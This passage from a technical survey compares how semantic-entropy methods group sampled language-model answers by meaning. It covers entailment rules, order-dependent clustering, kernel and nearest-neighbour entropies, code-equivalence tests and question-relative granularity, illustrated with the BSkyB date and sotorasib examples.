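Kaur and colleagues compute the probability of entailment in each direction and keep the larger one. They average this number over all the members of a group and compare it with a score for starting a new group. With their settings, a new answer joins the best existing group if its average exceeds a threshold that falls as groups accumulate, from one third with one group to one fifth with two and one seventh with three. When GPT-4 decided which answers were correct, their method scored 0.2 to 0.7 points higher on average than the strict version, on a 100-point measure of accuracy as a system declines more questions. They changed the relation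 and the grouping procedure together, so the result does not show which change helped.

Liu (2025), in *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models*, calls two texts equivalent when one is true if and only if the other is, and proves that this is an equivalence relation. The definition can be read in two ways. If the texts must agree in every possible situation, it is the same as mutual entailment, and Liu does say elsewhere that equivalent texts imply one another. If they only have to agree in the actual world, every false answer to any question falls into one class. "Rome" and "London" would then be equivalent answers to "What is the capital of France?", and nobody could group the answers without already knowing which were true. Liu also acknowledges that the relation does not capture partial agreement, as when two texts agree on some claims and conflict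 on others.

The judge in VISTA is Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small language model. Liao and colleagues ask it whether one response logically entails another, but also tell it to "ignore differences in wording or detail level" and to check whether the first response's core claim covers the second's. They ask in both directions and require a yes each time. These instructions conflict, because a difference in detail is often the reason entailment runs only one way. Some relaxation was necessary because the responses could run to 1,000 tokens, and two paragraphs about the same photograph will hardly ever entail each other in full. The prompt includes a statement that both responses answer the same question but omits the question itself, so the judge must identify the core claim from the responses alone.

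The table shows what an error-free judge would decide under each rule for pairs of replies to "What is the capital of France?"

| Rule | "Paris" and "Paris, on the Seine" | "Paris" and "A European city" | "Paris" and "I think it's Paris" | "Rome" and "London" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict two-way entailment | Different | Different | Different | Different |
| Non-defeating | Same | Same | Different | Different |
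| Stronger direction | Same | Same | Different | Different |
| Same truth value in the actual world | Same | Same | Depends on the speaker | Same |
| Core claim, ignoring detail | Same | Unclear | Probably the same | Different |

The non-defeating rule and the stronger direction give the same result for all four pairs. If one answer entails another and could be true, both could be true together, so a perfect judge would never find a contradiction between them. The ban on contradictions matters with real classifiers, which may return "entailment" in one direction and "contradiction" in the other.

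Under both of these rules, matching is no longer guaranteed to be an equivalence relation. "A European city" matches both "Paris" and "Rome", but "Paris" and "Rome" contradict each other. Likewise, "1998" matches both "1 October 1998" and "3 May 1998". One vague answer can link several incompatible ones, and the groups may then depend on the order in which the algorithm compares answers.

The looser rules also fail on arithmetic if the judge applies classical logic. An impossible statement entails everything, including the correct answer, so the stronger direction would put 51, 52 and 54 in one group. The non-defeating rule would separate even two identical replies of 52, because an impossible statement cannot be true together with anything, including itself, and so contradicts every answer.

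### Equivalence tests for code and mathematics

A computer program is not true or false, so it cannot entail anything. In *Functional Entropy*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) nevertheless used DeBERTa, an NLI model, to judge programs. They sampled solutions from five language models to 1,711 problems in Python, Java and SQL. DeBERTa put nearly all the solutions to a problem in one group, whether or not they did the same thing, and most of the resulting AUROC scores were between 0.47 and 0.58. With long and short answers in English, it does the opposite and splits them into too many groups.

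The replacement method groups programs using a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge whether two programs would produce the same outputs for all valid inputs. Entropy over these groups reached AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 on Python, 0.63 to 0.70 on Java and 0.67 to 0.84 on SQL. Since the sampled programs were the same, the improvement came from changing the relation and the judge. The judge can only approximate this relation, because no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike.

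Other researchers run the programs. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) groups two programs if their outputs are identical on a fixed set of test inputs. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) does the same but also counts crashes as outcomes, labeled by error type. Two programs that fail on the same input with different errors therefore go into different groups, even though a user might regard both as broken.

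Having identical outputs on a fixed list of inputs is a true equivalence relation, and it separates a program that always returns 52 from one that always returns 54. If the programs are deterministic and all the test inputs are valid, the only possible error is grouping programs that differ on an untried input. For example, two sorting functions that differ only on an empty list count as the same until someone tests an empty list. Each added test can only split groups, so discrete semantic entropy stays the same or rises as the list grows.

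*Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs* (2025) uses a language model to search for inputs on which programs behave differently. It starts with all the programs in one group, picks a pair from the largest group, and generates a test meant to separate them. If the test succeeds, it splits every group whose members disagree on it, and the search continues up to a fixed number of tests. A filter discards spurious counterexamples, since an input that the task never allows could separate two equally good solutions. The final grouping depends on how thorough the search was and how well the filter worked.

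*Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) uses symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols that stand for any input, instead of on particular inputs, and records the conditions and formulas along each path. Two programs count as equivalent if all their corresponding records align. This covers many inputs at once, but it may treat two programs as different when they reach the same result by different routes, such as adding the numbers from 1 to $n$ in a loop and computing $n(n+1)/2$.

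Bouchard and colleagues recommend running the code when good tests and a safe environment are available, and asking a language model when a program depends on something like a private database.

For mathematical answers, the corresponding test is whether their values are equal. It treats 1/2 and 0.5 as the same answer, and 52 and 54 as different answers. Algebra software can extend the test to formulas by checking whether their difference simplifies to zero. Unlike exact equality, equality within a tolerance is not an equivalence relation. With a tolerance of 0.05, 1.04 matches both 1.00 and 1.08, which do not match each other.

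## When the judge's verdicts do not form consistent groups

A judge compares answers two at a time, so its verdicts can be inconsistent. It may decide that A means the same as B, and B the same as C, but that A and C differ. No grouping of the three answers agrees with all three verdicts, so the entropy depends on which verdict the grouping procedure overrides.

Under a lenient rule, even an error-free judge can give verdicts that do not form consistent groups, because a vague answer may match two precise answers that contradict each other. A threshold has the same effect when small differences add up. Asked how a patient died, a model might answer "heart attack", "cardiac arrest" and "heart failure". A judge that requires a probability of entailment above 0.5 might match "heart attack" with "cardiac arrest" and "cardiac arrest" with "heart failure", but not "heart attack" with "heart failure".

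Ordinary mistakes are enough too. Kuhn and colleagues found their judge right on 92.7% of the trivia answers they labelled by hand. Suppose this rate holds for three answers that all mean the same, and that errors are independent. The verdicts are inconsistent when exactly one of the three is wrong, which has a probability of

$$3\times 0.073\times 0.927^2 \approx 0.19.$$

Kuhn and colleagues acknowledged in an appendix that their judge sometimes accepts pairs that are not quite equivalent, so strictly there is no unique set of classes, and the groups might depend on the order of comparison. They noticed no problem in practice, because the equivalences usually looked clear-cut when they inspected the outputs. This may not hold for messier answers. When they sampled at temperature 1.5, many answers were nonsensical combinations of words from the passage, and the judge was right in only 61%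 of the 100 cases they checked. By the same calculation, 44% of triples would be inconsistent at that accuracy.

### The greedy algorithm and the order of the answers

The standard algorithm compares each new answer with the first answer in each existing group. It is greedy, meaning it places each answer once and never moves it. It may never compare two later members of the same group with each other.

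An answer can also match two representatives. Kuhn and colleagues' pseudocode has no instruction to stop after the first match, but each answer has to end up in one group, and the examples below use the group of the first representative it matches. *Propaganda AI* (2025), a study of how language models diverge in meaning, uses a different loop with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. It repeatedly takes the first answer without a group, compares it with all later answers and puts the matches in its group. As printed, this loop does not skip answers that already have a group, so an answer that matches two representatives ends up with the later one. If the verdicts are consistent, both versions give the same groups.

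The non-defeating rule matches two answers if either entails the other and neither contradicts the other. Under this rule, the grouping of "1998", "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998" depends on their order. The judge correctly matches each exact date with "1998", which it entails, and correctly finds that the two dates contradict each other. If "1998" comes first, it becomes the representative and both dates match it, so all three answers form one group and the entropy is zero. If an exact date comes first, "1998" joins it and the other date starts its own group, so the groups have two members and one, and the entropy is 0.64.

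The same thing can happen in a realistic sample. Suppose a model gives the October date four times, the March date four times and "1998" twice. Sampling puts the answers in random order, so "1998" comes first one time in five. When it does, the entropy is zero and the model looks certain, although it is evenly divided between two dates. Otherwise, the groups have six and four answers and the entropy is 0.67.

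Order matters in another way for the full version of semantic entropy, which weights answers by the model's probabilities. Suppose the three answers have probabilities of 0.5 for October, 0.2 for March and 0.3 for "1998". If October comes first, "1998" joins its group, the two groups have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the entropy is 0.50. If March comes first, "1998" joins March instead, each group has probability 0.5, and the entropy is 0.69.

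Bouchard and colleagues measured how much the order of the programs matters when a language model groups them by what they do. They used 100 Python problems and 100 SQL problems, with ten sampled programs per problem from both their strongest and their weakest model. They then recomputed three uncertainty scores with the programs in ten random orders. The AUROC varied little, and scores from different runs correlated above 0.82 in all twelve combinations of score, language and model, and above 0.94 in ten of them. One of the three scores doesn't use groups, so its variation came only from the judge, whose verdict can change when the same input is repeated.

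These results are reassuring for code, where two programs either behave alike or don't, so only the judge's errors can make the verdicts inconsistent. For dates or places, however, a lenient rule creates conflicts that a better judge would not remove. Even with a high correlation over 100 problems, a few scores could also jump between zero and a much larger value, which matters to anyone who uses a threshold.

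### Other ways to turn verdicts into groups

A researcher can remove the dependence on order by collecting the verdicts for all pairs before forming any groups. Ten answers form 45 pairs, which is also the most the greedy algorithm would compare.

Liao and colleagues link any two responses that entail each other and treat each connected set of responses as a group. *HEDGE* (2025), a method for detecting hallucinations in models that answer questions about images, also merges groups wherever it finds a link. Order no longer matters, but the three dates always form one group, because "1998" connects the other two. *HEDGE* adds a filter for contradictions to stop opposites from merging. A filter that only removes direct links would not help, since the two exact dates have no direct link. A filter on whole groups would separate them, but the result would depend on which date joined "1998" first.

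At the other extreme, an answer may join a group only if it matches every member. The three dates then always form a group of two and a group of one, but the order of the answers still determines whether the vague date is grouped with one or the other of the remaining dates.

Kaur and colleagues chose an intermediate method that averages an answer's match with all the members of a group. They had noticed irrelevant answers in the same group and suspected that an answer could too easily match a single member by mistake. But their method still processes the answers in sequence, and with one existing group its threshold is only one third. Suppose a perfect judge gives matches a probability of 1 and contradictions a probability of 0, and the group contains "1998" and the first exact date. The second exact date scores 1 with "1998" and 0 with the first date, so its average is 0.5 and it joins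 the group.

The table shows the entropy of the three dates under each rule.

| Rule | "1998" first | "1998" second | "1998" last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, one representative | 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Average over members | 0 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Connected pieces | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Match with every member | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The rules also respond differently to the judge's errors. The next table shows the chance that each rule still finds the right groups if errors are independent. The first column of figures is for ten paraphrases of one meaning, with a judge that misses 10% of true matches. The second is for five answers each for two meanings, with a judge that wrongly matches 2% of pairs.

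| Rule | One meaning, some false splits | Two meanings, some false merges |
|---|---|---|
| Connected pieces | over 99.9% | 60% |
| Greedy, one representative | 39% | 90% |
| Match with every member | 1% | 98% |

Using connected pieces as groups magnifies the effect of false matches. Two groups of five answers have 25 pairs between them, and a false match in any one of these pairs joins all ten answers. The risk grows quickly with the number of answers. Liao and colleagues pool 60 responses from six models, and two meanings with 30 responses each would have 900 pairs between them. A judge that wrongly matched one such pair in 200 would almost certainly join the two groups. False splits do little harm under this rule, because a paraphrase stays in its group as long as the judge matches it to at least one other answer there.

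Requiring a match with every member magnifies false splits instead, since all 45 verdicts, one for each pair, must be right to keep ten paraphrases together. The greedy algorithm uses only the nine verdicts that compare the first answer with the others. It is therefore less likely to split the paraphrases by mistake, but it gives the first answer far more influence than the rest.

On the same verdicts, connected pieces always give the lowest entropy of these three rules. Every group that the greedy algorithm or the unanimity rule forms lies inside one connected piece, so the pieces either match those groups or merge them, and merging cannot raise the entropy. If connected pieces and unanimity give the same groups, the verdicts are consistent and the order of the answers doesn't matter. If the groups differ, the difference between the two entropies shows how much the score for that question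 depends on the grouping rule.

Liu proposed spectral clustering partly because the greedy groups depend on order. It uses all the verdicts and allows for some being wrong, modeling them as a random graph in which two texts have a link with probability $p$ if they mean the same and $q$ if they don't. Let $E$ be the matrix of verdicts, with 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and $D$ the diagonal matrix that counts each text's matches. The algorithm computes the first $K$ eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian, $L = D - E$. These give each text a position in $K$ dimensions, where texts with many shared links lie close together. A standard clustering algorithm then sorts the positions into $K$ groups.

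Liu proves that the estimated entropy converges to the true value as the number of texts grows, because random errors average out over many pairs. The clustering error shrinks like $1/n$, faster than the sampling error. In simulations with 30 to 70 texts, the estimate was usually close when $p-q$ was above about 0.4 and usually poor below that, a threshold the theory does not predict.

The proof assumes that the researcher knows $K$ and that no group is too small. The second assumption excludes a near-unanimous set with one dissenting answer, where a single misplacement changes the entropy most. Cross-validation can estimate $K$, but ten answers provide little data for this. For the three dates, $K$ determines the entropy, which is zero for one group, 0.64 for two and 1.10 for three. With $K=2$, "1998" is exactly halfway between the two dates, so the algorithm assigns it arbitrarily. More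 data would not resolve this, because an accurate judge applying the non-defeating rule would link "1998" to both dates every time.

### Kernel language entropy

Some methods avoid the problem by not forming groups. Kernel language entropy, which Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues introduced in 2024, computes an entropy directly from a matrix of similarities between answers. It therefore does not require transitivity, and the order of the answers does not affect the result.

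McCabe and colleagues, who reimplemented the method, describe its steps. An NLI model compares each pair of answers in both directions. Let $g(i,j)$ be 1 if answer $i$ entails answer $j$, 0.5 if the verdict is neutral and 0 if it is a contradiction. The weight of the link between two answers is

$$w_{ij} = g(i,j) + g(j,i),$$

which ranges from 0 for mutual contradiction to 2 for mutual entailment. The next step forms the Laplacian $L = D - W$, where $W$ contains the weights and $D$ is the diagonal matrix of their row totals, and then the heat kernel

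$$K = e^{-tL}.$$

One can picture heat that starts at one answer and flows along the links for a time $t$. The entry $K_{ij}$ is the amount that has reached answer $j$ from answer $i$, so answers with strong direct or indirect links become similar. After rescaling $K$ so that its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ sum to one, the method takes their entropy,

$$VNE(K) = -\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i.$$

This is the von Neumann entropy, which comes from quantum physics. The eigenvalues take the place of the group probabilities. One large eigenvalue means the answers are nearly all alike, and many equal ones mean they have little in common.

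Hoche and colleagues note that the method reduces to semantic entropy when the kernel is block-diagonal, meaning that answers in different groups have zero similarity. The answers inside each group must also be fully similar. For $M$ answers, one such kernel has $K_{ij} = 1/M$ if $i$ and $j$ are in the same group and 0 otherwise. Each group of $n_c$ answers then forms a block of identical entries whose only non-zero eigenvalue is $n_c/M$, the group's share of the answers, so the result is discrete semantic entropy. Replacing $1/M$ with $\sqrt{p_i p_j}$, where $p_i$ is the normalised probability of answer $i$, makes each eigenvalue the total probability of a group and gives the full version of semantic entropy.

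Graded weights make the score less sensitive to isolated errors. Suppose ten answers all mean the same, but the judge wrongly returns "neutral" in both directions for one of the 45 pairs. If that pair includes the first answer, the greedy algorithm may put one answer in its own group, which raises semantic entropy from 0 to 0.33. Kernel language entropy with $t = 0.3$, the default that McCabe and colleagues used, rises only from 0.15 to 0.16. If the judge returns "neutral" for all 45 pairs, perhaps because every answer adds some detail, both scores rise much more, kernel language entropy to 1.30 and semantic entropy to its maximum of 2.30.

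### Nearest-neighbour entropy

*Beyond Semantic Entropy* (Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) starts from a different problem. When every answer has its own group, discrete semantic entropy is at its maximum, whether the answers are near-paraphrases or have nothing in common. On one of the paper's five question-answering datasets, the number of semantic groups rose with answer length, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Across all five, answers from Llama-3.1-8B averaged 4.1 words, against 2.3 for the older Llama2-7B.

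Their replacement uses a similarity function $f$ and a scale $\tau$. For $n$ answers $a_1,\dots,a_n$ to a question $q$,

$$SNNE(q) = -\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp\left(\frac{f(a_i,a_j\mid q)}{\tau}\right).$$

The inner sum is large when an answer closely resembles some of the others, and the minus sign makes a large sum count as low uncertainty. The exponential gives the most similar answers the most weight, so a few odd answers affect the score less than they would affect a plain average. A second version replaces $1/n$ with each answer's normalised probability.

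Semantic entropy is also a special case of this formula. If $f = \tau\ln(1/n)$ for two answers in the same group and $f = -\infty$ for two answers in different groups, each answer in the same group adds $1/n$ to the inner sum and every other answer adds nothing. The sum is then $n_c/n$, and the score is discrete semantic entropy. Nguyen and colleagues get the full version from the weighted formula by replacing $1/n$ in the definition of $f$ with the normalised probability of the second answer.

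These special cases assume that someone has already decided which answers are in the same group, because $f$ cannot take those values without a finished partition. The proofs therefore do not show that the method can do without a judge. McCabe and colleagues point out that the settings that reproduce semantic entropy are not necessarily the ones researchers use in experiments.

In their own experiments, Nguyen and colleagues used ROUGE-L for $f$. It scores two texts by the longest sequence of words they share in the same order, so the judge here measures word overlap. It gives "1 October 1998" and "1998" a similarity of 0.50, but gives "1 October 1998" and "3 October 1998" 0.67, although they contradict each other. A long sentence that names the drug target KRAS G12C would be almost identical to the same sentence with KRAS G12D. Unlike ROUGE-L, an entailment judge could tell these answers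 apart.

### Similarity and scale in place of a partition

Both methods still depend on a judge, although they remove the dependence on order and the need to put a borderline answer in one group or another. If an NLI model misclassifies a pair of answers, the error changes a weight instead of a group. Liang and colleagues classify methods by the relation they assume between outputs. Methods based on groups need this relation to be symmetric and transitive. Graph methods such as kernel language entropy do not need it to be transitive, but they still take it from outside the model.

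The new methods also have settings. Kernel language entropy requires choosing how much a neutral verdict counts and how long the heat flows. A neutral verdict is set to count half as much as an entailment. The table gives the scores for three identical answers, the three dates, and three answers that are as different as the similarity measure allows.

| Method and scale | Identical | The three dates | As different as possible |
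|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel language entropy, $t=0.3$ | 0.73 | 0.98 | 1.10 |
| Kernel language entropy, $t=1$ | 0.03 | 0.5 | 1.10 |
| Nearest-neighbour entropy, $\tau=0.1$ | −11.10 | −10.01 | −10.00 |
| Nearest-neighbour entropy, $\tau=1$ | −2.10 | −1.77 | −1.55 |
| Nearest-neighbour entropy, $\tau=10$ | −1.20 | −1.16 | −1.13 |

Three identical answers no longer score zero, and nearest-neighbour entropy is negative throughout, so neither score can be read as an entropy over answers. The scale $\tau$ controls granularity. At $\tau=0.1$, the three dates score almost the same as three answers with no words in common. At $\tau=1$, their score is a little over halfway between the scores for identical answers and for answers with no words in common. As $\tau$ approaches zero, only exact matches count, and the score ranks questions as discrete entropy would if only identical answers were grouped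 together. When $\tau$ is large, the score behaves like average similarity.

The scale had little effect on how well the score ranked questions. Nguyen and colleagues tried scales from 0.1 to 100 on question answering, and the AUROC of the unweighted version stayed between 0.830 and 0.832 for Llama-3.1-8B and between 0.832 and 0.838 for Phi-3-mini. But a threshold set at one scale would be useless at another. The similarity function mattered more in some tasks. On summaries, replacing ROUGE-L with an NLI model lowered their measure of how well the score identifies bad outputs from 0.64 to 0.57.

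Nearest-neighbour entropy and kernel language entropy have both detected wrong answers better than semantic entropy, though studies disagree on which of the two is better. Nguyen and colleagues report an average AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B of 0.83 for nearest-neighbour entropy, 0.79 for discrete semantic entropy, and between 0.78 and 0.80 for two versions of kernel language entropy. On Llama2-7B, which gave shorter answers, nearest-neighbour entropy led discrete semantic entropy by only 0.01. McCabe and colleagues compared eleven methods on partly different datasets and ranked kernel language entropy in the top three, nearest-neighbour entropy sixth, and semantic entropy seventh or lower.

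The studies marked answers differently, which may explain part of their disagreement. Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer as right if it shared enough words with the reference, so word overlap determined both the uncertainty score and the mark. A wordy but correct answer could be scored as uncertain and marked wrong, which would favour their method. McCabe and colleagues had a language model rate the answers for consistency with the reference.

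Without groups, it is also harder to tell why a score is high. A researcher who gets 0.64 from two groups of dates can read the answers, see that one group contains only "3 March 1998", and decide whether the judge was right to separate it. An eigenvalue of a heat kernel does not correspond to any particular answer. McCabe and colleagues suggest that both methods may give up some interpretability for better detection, partly because they are more complex and have more settings to choose.

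## Which differences count as differences in meaning

Farquhar and colleagues give an example where semantic entropy raised a false alarm even though the judge followed its rule. They asked LLaMA 2 Chat (70B) when BSkyB, a British satellite broadcaster, launched its digital service. Two of the three sampled answers they show give the date as 1 October 1998, and the other gives only the year. The judge put the year in a separate group, and the method reported a confabulation. Groups of two and one have a discrete semantic entropy of 0.64, although all three answers can be true together.

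Farquhar and colleagues blame overly sensitive grouping, saying that the difference between a full date and a year matters in some contexts but probably not in this one. But the judge was right by the test of two-way entailment, because the full date entails the year but the year does not entail the full date.

The judge did not always apply the test so strictly. In another of their examples, the question is which sector of construction covers refineries, power plants and mills. Two of the answers shown name the industrial sector, and one names the heavy industrial sector. Again only the more specific answer entails the other, yet the judge put all three in one group, which gives an entropy of zero. The judge must have used some criterion for which details matter, and neither its prompt nor the definition of entailment supplies one.

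In the same paper's sotorasib example, the model sometimes named KRAS G12D as the drug's target instead of KRAS G12C. The last letter stands for the amino acid that replaces glycine at position 12 of the protein, which is cysteine in G12C and aspartic acid in G12D. Sotorasib works by binding to that cysteine, so a judge lenient enough to merge the two answers would hide a medical error.

The dates differ by two words and should probably be grouped together, while the drug targets differ by one letter and must stay apart, so a threshold on wording cannot get both cases right. A rule that separates only contradictory answers gets both right, because the day and the year are compatible and the two targets are not. But that rule would fail on other questions. If someone asks which gene codes for the protein that sotorasib targets, "KRAS G12C" and "KRAS G12D" both give the right gene and should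 count as the same answer. If a lawyer asks on what day a contract ended, "1998" does not answer the question, and a model that gives only the year half the time may not know the day. No fixed granularity suits every question, because the same two answers may need to be merged for one question and separated for another.

People who evaluate question-answering systems faced this problem long before semantic entropy was introduced. *How to Evaluate your Question Answering System Every Day* (2000) points out that George Washington died in 1799, in the 18th century and in the second millennium. All three answers are correct, but people would want only the first, or possibly the second. *InFact* (2025) gives a similar list of answers for Barack Obama's place of birth, from a hospital to Honolulu to the United States.

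### How a question divides the possibilities

If the right granularity varies with the question, perhaps the question determines it. A well-known theory in linguistics and logic supports this idea. In *Questions*, a 2011 handbook chapter, Groenendijk and Stokhof build on three principles from the philosopher Charles Hamblin. The first is that an answer is a statement, even when the speaker says only one word of it. The second is that the possible answers to a question exclude one another and together cover every possibility. The third is that knowing what a question means is knowing what counts as an answer to it. A question therefore partitions the possible situations into blocks, one for each answer. For "What is the capital of France?", one block contains every situation in which Paris is the capital, another contains every situation in which Lyon is, and so on.

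A statement answers the question completely if all the situations in which it is true lie within a single block. It is a partial answer if it rules out at least one block. For a question $Q$ and two complete answers $A$ and $B$, each true in at least one situation, we can then define sameness relative to the question:

$$A \sim_Q B \quad\text{when}\quad A\subseteq q \ \text{ and }\ B\subseteq q \ \text{ for some block } q \text{ of } Q.$$

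This is an equivalence relation because the blocks do not overlap. Unlike two-way entailment, it also allows for extra detail, so "Paris" and "Paris, a romantic city" match because they lie in the same block. Groenendijk and Stokhof would rank the shorter reply higher, since both replies exclude the same alternatives and the longer one adds information that the question did not ask for. The definition still does not cover wrong sums, because they are true in no situation.

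The theory explains why the two drug targets, which are mutations in the same gene, differ when the question asks for the exact target and match when it asks for the gene. Groenendijk and Stokhof say that one question entails another when each block of the first question's partition lies inside a block of the second's. For example, "On what day did the service launch?" entails "In what year did it launch?" The question about the day gives a finer partition, so the entropy of the same full dates is at least as high under it as under the question about the year.

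For BSkyB, though, the question was only "when". If this means "in what year", both replies lie in the 1998 block and the entropy is zero. If it means "on what day", the full date picks out one block, while "1998" leaves 365. "1998" is then a partial answer, and the partition has no block for it. The judge was clearly wrong to treat it as a rival to the full date. Merging the two would also be a guess, since "1998" might refer to another day, or to no particular day.

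A grouping method based on the question would therefore need an extra rule for partial answers. It would also need a way to determine which partition the word "when" expresses, because the wording leaves that open. According to the entry on questions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a direct answer is one that "completely, but just completely" answers the question, and theorists disagree about whether every question has a definite set of direct answers.

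### The asker's purpose

Groenendijk and Stokhof discuss an example from the linguist Jonathan Ginzburg in which the same question needs a more precise answer in one situation than in another. A traveller who has just stepped off a plane at Schiphol Airport asks, "Where am I?", and so does someone who has just stepped out of a taxi on Dam Square, in the middle of Amsterdam. "In Amsterdam" might satisfy the air passenger but is unlikely to help the taxi passenger. Similarly, "Who attended the lecture?" may call for names or job titles, depending on why someone wants to know. Groenendijk and Stokhof call such cases a major challenge for existing theories and leave open how far those theories can adapt.

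In *Goal-driven Answers in the Cards Dialogue Corpus*, Potts (2012) measured the effect in 1,266 recorded games. In each game, two players moved through a maze, typing messages to each other, and tried to collect six consecutive cards of one suit. Neither could see where the other was, so they often asked "Where are you?" The 849 answers ranged from "bottom" to descriptions that gave the number of squares from a wall. Potts looked at where players stood when they used each description and measured its vagueness as the entropy of those positions, in bits. He predicted vaguer answers when players were dividing up the maze for a search than when they wanted to meet or to find a particular card.

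The answers were vaguer during searches by 0.27 bits on average, which means they described an area about a fifth larger. In games where both players could make the same number of moves, the difference was 0.73 bits, or an area about two-thirds larger. In the other games, one player could hardly move and usually waited in a corner, so even a short phrase such as "top right" was precise enough. Precision also varied a lot for other reasons, but the purpose measurably affected the answers even though the question hardly changed.

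The judge used to compute semantic entropy rarely has information about who is asking or why, and the prompt that Farquhar and colleagues gave to GPT-3.5 includes none. A researcher could add a sentence about the purpose, for example that the user is compiling a timeline of British television. In a benchmark, however, there is usually no asker to consult, and the person who wrote the reference answer has in effect chosen how specific an answer must be. Farquhar and colleagues used a second judge, GPT-4, to decide whether the model's answer meant the same as the reference answer in the context of the question, and its standard may differ from the first judge's. If GPT-4 accepts a year in place of a full date and the entailment judge does not, a correct answer gets a high uncertainty score, which lowers the AUROC.

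When the purpose of a question is unknown, one option is to compute the entropy at several levels of detail. Suppose a model answers 1 October 1998 five times, 3 October three times and 12 October twice. Its entropy is 1.03 by day and zero by month, so the model is consistent enough for someone who needs the month but not for someone who needs the day. This approach is practical for dates and places, which have natural levels of detail, but much harder for a question such as what a protein does.

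*Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, 2024) compares each answer with a set of correct ones at different levels of detail, such as "August 4, 1961" and "1961" for Obama's birth, and scores accuracy and informativeness separately. It also introduces a decoding method that aggregates responses into a final answer only as precise as the model's uncertainty allows. This method raised accuracy by nearly 20 points on average when coarser answers were accepted. A bare year may therefore be a sensible reply from a model that does not know the day. But a model that knows the day may also leave it out for brevity, and the sampled answers look the same in both cases.

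### Ambiguous questions and free choice

Some questions have several correct answers that differ in meaning at any reasonable granularity. Groenendijk and Stokhof imagine a tourist in Amsterdam who asks where to buy an Italian newspaper. "At the Central Railway Station" and "At the Athenaeum bookstore" are both complete answers, and both can be true. A distributor who asks the same question may want a list of every shop, and the possible answers form a partition only on that reading. Groenendijk and Stokhof conclude that the question probably has two distinct readings, rather than a single reading that the tourist is content to have partly answered. Their reason is that "Not at the Bijenkorf", which names a department store, would be a partial answer for the distributor but is no use to the tourist.

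"Name a continent" is the simplest case. A model that picks evenly among the seven continents has a semantic entropy of ln 7, or about 1.95, and one that always says "Asia" has zero. Both models may know all seven. The judge is right to separate "Asia" from "Africa", because they mean different things, but the entropy then reflects how the model chooses and does not measure its ignorance.

McCabe and colleagues built a small dataset of such questions, called POTATO, by asking GPT-4-turbo for questions that request one answer but have several correct ones. Their prompt contrasts "Name a continent on Earth", which has seven correct answers, with "Name all the continents on Earth", which has one. A person then removed duplicates and questions with only one correct answer, leaving 131 questions with up to 722 correct answers each. They collected 100 replies to each question from GPT-4o-mini,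 and a person sorted the replies by meaning. The number of different meanings correlated only weakly with the number of correct answers, so allowing higher entropy on questions with more correct answers is not enough to correct for free choice. McCabe and colleagues conclude that the scores they studied may be better understood as indicators of semantic diversity, which need not imply error.

*Variability Need Not Imply Error* (Ilia and Aziz, 2024) argues that varied answers can all be adequate, using the question "What is a date?" The word can mean a calendar day, a fruit or a romantic meeting. One hypothetical model spreads its answers evenly over several adequate meanings, and another spreads them just as evenly but includes nonsense. Semantic entropy gives both the same score. A third model repeats one nonsensical answer most of the time, so its entropy is lower and it looks fairly certain.

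Ilia and Aziz propose asking a judge whether each sampled answer is adequate under some plausible reading of the question, rather than comparing the answers with each other. They use the share of adequate answers as the model's confidence. They tested this on OPT, an older family of models, at sizes from 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. The share of adequate answers predicted correctness better than semantic entropy did, on both clear and ambiguous questions. Part of this advantage may come from how they scored semantic entropy. They divided it by the highest value possible for the number of groups found, so an even split between two meanings gets the same score as ten unrelated answers.

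Counting adequate answers would also solve the BSkyB case, since the year and the full date are both acceptable whether or not they mean the same. But judging adequacy requires knowledge of the subject. To detect a problem with sotorasib, the judge must recognize that G12D is the wrong target, whereas for semantic entropy it only has to distinguish G12C from G12D. Ilia and Aziz had a language model rate adequacy from its own knowledge for the ambiguous trivia questions, so the method may fail where that model lacks the relevant knowledge too. The judge must also still decide how precise an answer must be, such as whether "the second millennium" is an adequate date for Washington's death.

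Vashurin and colleagues keep the groups and try to separate the variation that comes from an unclear question. They use a language model to generate clarified versions of the question and compare the answers to each version. For a single model, if $z$ is a clarified version with probability $p(z)$, the entropy of all the answers together is

$$H(Y) = \sum_z p(z)\,H(Y\mid z) + S.$$

The sum is the average entropy that remains once the question is clear. The remainder $S$, called specification uncertainty, is the entropy that clarification removes. With several models, a further term measures disagreement between them. If "date" has three equally likely senses and the model always gives one answer for each, the entropy is ln 3, or 1.10, and all of it is specification uncertainty. If a model guesses evenly among three drug targets however carefully someone words the question, the entropy is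 again 1.10 but $S$ is zero.

One experiment tested whether these quantities could pick out the 1,141 ambiguous questions among the 1,971 in AmbigQA. Total entropy had an AUROC of only about 0.52, barely better than chance, while $S$ reached 0.60 to 0.67 depending on the models. On another dataset, made of 1,000 questions and damaged copies of them, $S$ reached 0.77 to 0.79 and total entropy 0.66 to 0.76. The separation is useful but far from reliable, and it depends on whether the generated clarifications include what the user meant.

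In principle, this method could also handle questions that don't specify how precise the answer should be. Suppose the model always answers "1998" when asked for BSkyB's launch year and "1 October 1998" when asked for the day. The two answers can stay in separate groups, but the method then attributes the whole 0.64 to $S$, and the system should ask the user how precise a date they want. A free-choice prompt such as "Name a continent" has nothing to clarify, so its entropy remains in the first term, where it looks the same as guessing.

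### Long answers and the choice of claims

A paragraph contains many claims, and two paragraphs on the same subject usually agree on only some of them. Suppose two sampled biographies cover the same ten points and have a 90% chance of agreeing on each, independently of the others. They would agree on all ten only 35% of the time. A judge that requires full agreement would make the model appear very uncertain, while one that accepts broad agreement would overlook a single invented date.

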